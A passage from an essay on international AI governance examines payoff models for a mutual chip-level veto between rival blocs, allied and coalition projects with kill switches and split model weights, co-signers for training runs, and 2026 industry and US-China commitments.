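A commercial dispute later that year gave both sides more time to reconsider. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX had just bought. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not trust SpaceX to obey its terms of service, because businesses owned by Elon Musk had violated its contracts before. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the final date, which was the longest notice the contract permitted, and said it would not supply new models in the meantime.

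OpenAI's threat to withdraw its models from Cursor had a clear trigger and deadline, but it was modest. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could also use the models through their own OpenAI accounts or other cloud services. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to provide more compute for its models in Cursor.

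On 12 November, OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that kept its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and made its more advanced models available there. The agreement included stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. The companies did not disclose the financial terms.

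OpenAI may have used the deadline to obtain those protections, or it may have decided that losing a popular sales channel would cost too much. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* mentions speculation that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public, but says nothing confirms it. The threat worked without a cut-off if the protections are substantial, but if they are slight, SpaceX has learned that OpenAI may let a deadline pass and will have less reason to believe the next one.

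## Why states and developers might accept or refuse

A mutual veto can deter defection only after both blocs have accepted it, and the bloc that is ahead has less reason to accept. Aarne and Petrie also apply their payoff model to the decision to join, with unequal starting positions. Suppose bloc A has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race, victory is worth 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power, and a race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Racing is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to A, compared with 1 for an agreement, so A should refuse.

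Aarne and Petrie are more hopeful. They write that a leader with an 80 per cent chance of victory might still join, given plausible values. This holds for some values, but in their main example the leader joins only if its chance is below 74 per cent. To get A to join, B would have to persuade it that the risk of catastrophe is above about 17 per cent, or that victory is worth less than about 1.39.

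B, the trailing state, could also offer concessions until cooperation became worthwhile for A, the leader, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. B might accept fewer than half of the shared chips, for example, or lower its tariffs. With a 20 per cent chance of winning, B values the race at 0.27 and would gain 0.73 from an agreement, while A would lose 0.08. If a concession is worth as much to A as B gives up, any concession worth between 0.08 and 0.73 leaves both better off. B would do better to spread its concessions over time, because A could accept a single one and defect the next day.

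Some leaders want to win too much for any payment to work. If A and B both value victory at 3, racing is worth 2.16 to A and 0.54 to B. A would want at least 1.16 to join, but B gains only 0.46 from the agreement. With a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, no payment can satisfy both sides if each values victory at more than about 2.2.

American leaders still seem to place a high value on winning in AI. In November 2026, President Trump repeated his claim that whoever wins AI wins, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States must stay ahead. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes Trump as saying that he and President Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. Slogans are a poor measure of what a government would give up in a negotiation, but an American negotiator who took these literally would demand large concessions.

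### Bargaining early

The price of A's consent rises with its lead. With victory worth 1.5 and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the model gives these values:

| A's chance of winning | Value of racing to A | Value of racing to B | Least B must offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.81 | 0.54 | Nothing |
| 80% | 1.08 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 95% | 1.28 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 1.35 | 0 | 0.35 |

B becomes more willing to make concessions as it falls behind, but it has less to offer that A wants. Access to B's markets matters less to A once A's own economy is growing much faster, and B's army is less of a threat once A has better weapons. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect trailing states to press for a deal while their military and economic strength still gives them leverage. They think that even a trailing state with nuclear weapons would be in a weaker position later.

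A strong army also gives B leverage. If B might attack before its advantage disappears, A must include that in the risk of racing. If that raised the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 20 per cent, racing would be worth 0.96 to A instead of 1.08, and A would join on equal terms. But B would face the same risk, and its threat could start the war it was meant to avoid.

Bargaining early is difficult because neither government may yet believe that much is at stake, and B may expect to catch up. By the time both take the danger seriously, A may be too far ahead to accept equality.

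An early bargain must also hold after A pulls ahead. A can promise today to share its models in five years, but B needs a reason to believe A will keep that promise once B can no longer punish A for breaking it. A veto built into the chips partly addresses this problem, because B would still hold its signing key after its economy had fallen behind. For the same reason, A may be less willing to accept a veto than to make a promise.

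### Promising security instead of equality

A leading state might keep its lead but offer not to threaten its rivals. Aarne and Petrie call this a sovereignty guarantee. They distinguish it from a balance-of-power guarantee, which keeps any one state from getting too far ahead. A mutual veto is one way to do this. Others include limits on the size of training runs or on each country's total compute. All of these require the leader to give up much of its advantage, so Aarne and Petrie think leading states would greatly prefer a sovereignty guarantee if they could make one believable.

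In one version, A would promise not to develop anything that undermined B's nuclear deterrent, such as a very effective missile defence. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did something similar without special chips. But A's AI systems might discover a way to disable B's missiles that nobody had thought to ban. To rule this out, B would have to monitor all of A's research. Aarne and Petrie think this might be more feasible than it sounds if AI systems running on flexHEG chips eventually did most of the research, though it would still be very intrusive.

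A could instead promise not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons for attack. This would also protect countries without nuclear weapons. FlexHEGs might verify that a military drone's AI would refuse to take part in an offensive, an idea that Aarne and Petrie rank among their most speculative. The two sides would have to agree, for example, on whether a strike on an airfield across the border counted as defensive.

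B's main reason to hold out for a veto is that it can't easily renegotiate later. If A keeps its promise for ten years and then invents a weapon the promise doesn't cover, B will have to negotiate with a much richer and more advanced country. But if B fears only an attack, a veto over all frontier training asks A for more than B needs, and A may refuse the deal.

### A veto between rivals

The best argument for sharing a veto with a rival is that the rival is the party most likely to race. An alliance of friendly countries can restrain its own members but not a rival outside it. A veto shared between rivals restrains both, and neither has to trust the other's intentions as long as the locks work. It also gives each a say over the other's progress without a war, which matters most to a country that is strong now but expects to become weak.

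Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* calls a joint US-China project "neither feasible nor desirable". Rivals have worked together on particle physics and on the International Space Station, but Belfield points out that frontier AI has far more military value. A joint project would also give spies an excellent opportunity to steal the models.

The risk of espionage is a stronger objection to a shared laboratory, such as the one Goldstein and Salib propose, than to a veto over chips, because B can refuse to renew a licence without seeing A's weights. B would still learn something from the size and timing of A's runs, and its engineers would have to study the locks closely, so some risk would remain.

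### A project for allies

Belfield proposes that the United States develop frontier AI with its allies and leading companies, on the model of the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries share the costs and receive different levels of access. The Netherlands makes essential machines for chip production, Taiwan makes the chips, Britain and Canada have researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap electricity. With a clear lead, the project could take time to make its models safe. China might also fear it less than a purely American project, because the United States would find it hard to secretly prepare a surprise attack if it had to persuade its allies first.

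The allies would probably not have a veto. Belfield expects the United States to consult them and then decide for itself, since votes could end in gridlock or leave it outvoted. The data centres would be on American territory, with American guards, and an ally that objected could complain or leave.

The allies' threat to leave would give them some leverage, because the United States needs their supplies. Belfield imagines that they might start a rival project, and cites reports that the European Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. He calls this very much a second-best option, and doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would risk losing American military protection. Withholding supplies is also slower than a veto, because the Dutch government could block exports of new chipmaking machines but couldn't switch off chips already running in Texas.

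In the payoff model, an alliance can make an agreement with the rival less likely. If new allies raise A's chance of winning from 80 to 90 per cent, racing becomes worth about 1.22 to A, and the minimum B must offer nearly triples. According to Belfield, a country that cannot win has three choices: accept the other side's dominance, reach an agreement or threaten force. His plan ends with agreements between the allies and their adversaries, but by then the allies would have less need for an agreement.

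### MacAskill's coalition of democracies

The philosopher William MacAskill would give the allies more power. His research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), which he describes as work in progress, outlines a joint project founded by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. These nine countries would ban all other frontier training on their territory. MacAskill argues that such a coalition would be less likely than a single country to become a dictatorship, because each member would demand protection against the others. The project could also pause when its models became dangerous, because it would have no close competitor.

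The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision by itself, while four of the other founders would have to act together to block one.

MacAskill's draft treaty protects the smaller founders less than his summary does, because major decisions would need only two-thirds of the votes, without the founders' separate agreement. Companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the shares but could not vote. If they bought all 23 per cent, and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes. This is slightly more than two-thirds, so it could make even major decisions alone.

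The stronger checks are physical. Half of the project's compute would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The founders would also hold separate parts of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. If any founder could use the switches alone, all nine would have a veto, and New Zealand could halt the largest AI project in the world. Splitting the weights would not create a mutual veto, because no founder could block their release alone.

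MacAskill thinks the United States might accept these terms in return for money, researchers and first claim on new chips. The other countries could threaten to withhold chip-making machines or supply China instead. They could also buy large numbers of chips and offer them only to an international project. He admits that many of these threats are far outside current politics, but expects governments to act differently if they believe superintelligence is close. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump said in November 2026 he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. A government with that policy would be very unlikely to put half of its most important compute in other countries.

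MacAskill assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder. China could join later and buy shares, but as a non-founder it would have no kill switch and no part of the weights. MacAskill acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to a race or a war, which a veto between rivals is supposed to prevent.

### Refusing any foreign hold

A government may refuse to let any foreign country stop its computers, whatever it receives in return. Once hospitals, banks and armed forces depend on AI, a foreign approver could halt much of the country, and voters could not remove it from office. Anyone who stole the approver's signing key might be able to cause the same disruption. The approver would be most tempted to withhold approval in a crisis, when the country most needed its best models. In November, Bessent made the related argument that the best defence against attacks using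 Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

Baseline rules that keep hospitals and banks running would answer part of this objection. They wouldn't help with defence, because the models that matter most in a crisis are likely to be the newest ones, which the veto covers. A government that rejects foreign locks on its compute can still accept foreign inspectors. But if A refuses to give B any control over its compute, it can't expect control over B's.

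A country that can make or buy the compute and models it needs can most easily refuse a mutual veto. European governments had no veto when Washington suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, so a formal agreement that gave both sides one would have been an improvement for them.

### States without a veto

A mutual veto between blocs A and B protects each from the other, but it doesn't protect a third country, C. If chips everywhere need signatures from both A and B, C can lose its compute whenever either one objects, and it has no veto of its own. A and B might also agree to keep C from developing models that would compete with theirs. They could describe this as a safety rule, and the system would enforce it while working as intended.

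The technical safeguards against cheating don't prevent countries A and B from colluding. Aarne and Petrie note that other countries could trust a lock that A and B built together only if they trusted the two not to collude.

C would be safer if a licence from any one of several major states were enough to run its chips, because the chips would stop only if all of those states refused. But under that rule A and B would lose their veto over each other, so the blocs might require both signatures for frontier training sites in A and B, and only one for chips in other countries.

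Governments could also use the locks against their own citizens, for example by refusing licences to a newspaper or an opposition party. Aarne and Petrie would limit the agreement to real threats to international security, write protections into national laws or constitutions, and keep the locks out of personal phones and computers. They also point out that inspection gives governments less power to abuse than locks do, since a chip's owner always knows what proof is being requested and can refuse to provide it.

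MacAskill offers excluded countries benefits instead of power. A country that trained models above 10²⁷ operations only with permission would get cheap access to the project's models, a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a share of the profits. Countries that trained such models without permission would lose all AI-related trade. He reserves 5 per cent of the project's shares for equal division among cooperating countries and another 5 per cent for division by population. With 150 such countries, the equal part would come to about 0.03 per cent each. A seat on the board requires more than 1 per cent, so most of the world would share the profits without a vote on how the project earned them.

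Some middle-sized countries want more than that. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to use Britain's G20 presidency to agree an international AI "pact" at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying a Politico article, quotes a person familiar with the plan who said success would be an enormous victory for the middle powers. But few people knew what form the pact would take, and Burnham would need approval from both the United States and China.

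### Co-signers for a developer's training run

Chips that wait for a rival government's signature could just as well wait for a signature from a regulator or a competing company. Belfield describes multiparty control of this kind as "akin to distributing a veto". The possible co-signers differ in what they would know and in what they could stop:

| Co-signer | What it could see | What it could block | Main weakness |
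|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | The customer, the number of chips, their power use and network traffic | Runs on its own chips | It earns money from the run |
| Regulator | The developer's safety case and test results | Any run within its jurisdiction | The developer has no hold over it |
| Auditor | Usage reports, or more if it works inside the company | Nothing, unless the chips or the law require its signature | The developer may be paying it |
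| Rival developer | As much as the two companies agree to show each other | The other's large runs | It gains from delay |

A cloud provider already has a one-sided veto because it owns the chips and can switch them off, though it would lose a large customer by doing so. Some providers also invest in the developers they serve or train competing models, so they may approve a dangerous run or obstruct a safe one for commercial reasons. A developer with its own data centres doesn't need a provider.

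Belfield expects regulators to acquire a veto in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large runs, then submit evidence that each run was acceptably safe, and finally wait for approval, as companies do before launching a rocket. The evidence would cover the model's expected abilities, the developer's security and its plans for testing. He thinks the burden would be modest, because only a few companies do large runs, once or twice a year, and already plan them carefully.

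Belfield mentions a scheme for detecting undeclared runs, in which an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to return a solution in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns nothing else about the work, which protects the developer's secrets but leaves the auditor unable to tell a dangerous run from a harmless one.

The veto is mutual only if rival developers hold it over each other. Suppose companies X and Y each need the other's signature for runs above 10²⁷ operations, and X is two months ahead. If Y refuses to sign for three months on safety grounds, it takes the lead. X could respond by blocking Y's next run, but that helps X little if Y has just finished one. And if a third company, Z, hasn't joined, it benefits from every month that X and Y spend blocking each other.

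Competition law is another obstacle. In the United States and the European Union, it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, and it can forbid them from exchanging confidential plans. An agreement that lets X postpone Y's products looks much like a cartel, even if both companies want to avoid a catastrophe. Legislators could grant an exemption, or an independent body could hold the keys and sign for any run that met a published standard. That body would keep each company's plans from the other, but X would lose its veto over Y.

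### What developers promised in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. The news agency ANI reported that month that Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, developers to coordinate their pace, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

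An embedded evaluator may see a dangerous run while there is still time to stop it, but under these commitments the company doesn't need the evaluator's approval to continue. Anthropic and OpenAI would accept similar scrutiny without gaining any control over each other's chips. For a mutual veto, each company's hardware would have to be unable to run without approval from someone the other company had chosen. Coordinated pacing wouldn't create a veto either, because if OpenAI resumed early, Anthropic could only protest or resume too.

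Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia, which signed a White House accord in September, made more detailed promises on 3 December. They agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a White House statement that the companies would also publish a timetable for technical controls meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

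The statement does not give the auditor power to stop a run, or any company power over another. Nvidia's signature is still interesting because other developers depend on the chips it designs. Nvidia could in principle require an operating licence in its firmware and let several companies share control of that licence. The December promises do not include this.

### Talks between the United States and China

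No agreement announced by early December 2026 gave the United States or China control over the other's chips or models. Officials from the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The two governments then promised to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to open the incident channel, in announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

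In November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Shared methods could one day help A and B agree on which runs to approve. For now, both governments and their companies can ignore bad test results.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and reached the understanding on human control of military AI that Bessent later reported. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding. The day after the meeting, Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint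 guardrails", but gave no details or date.

The United States did use a one-sided power over compute that same week. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

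The rule lets Washington deny Chinese companies new chips, but it can't stop them from using the ones they already own. It may also weaken as China makes more of its own chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says that Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, as they try to build a domestic supply. He thinks they are probably many years behind.
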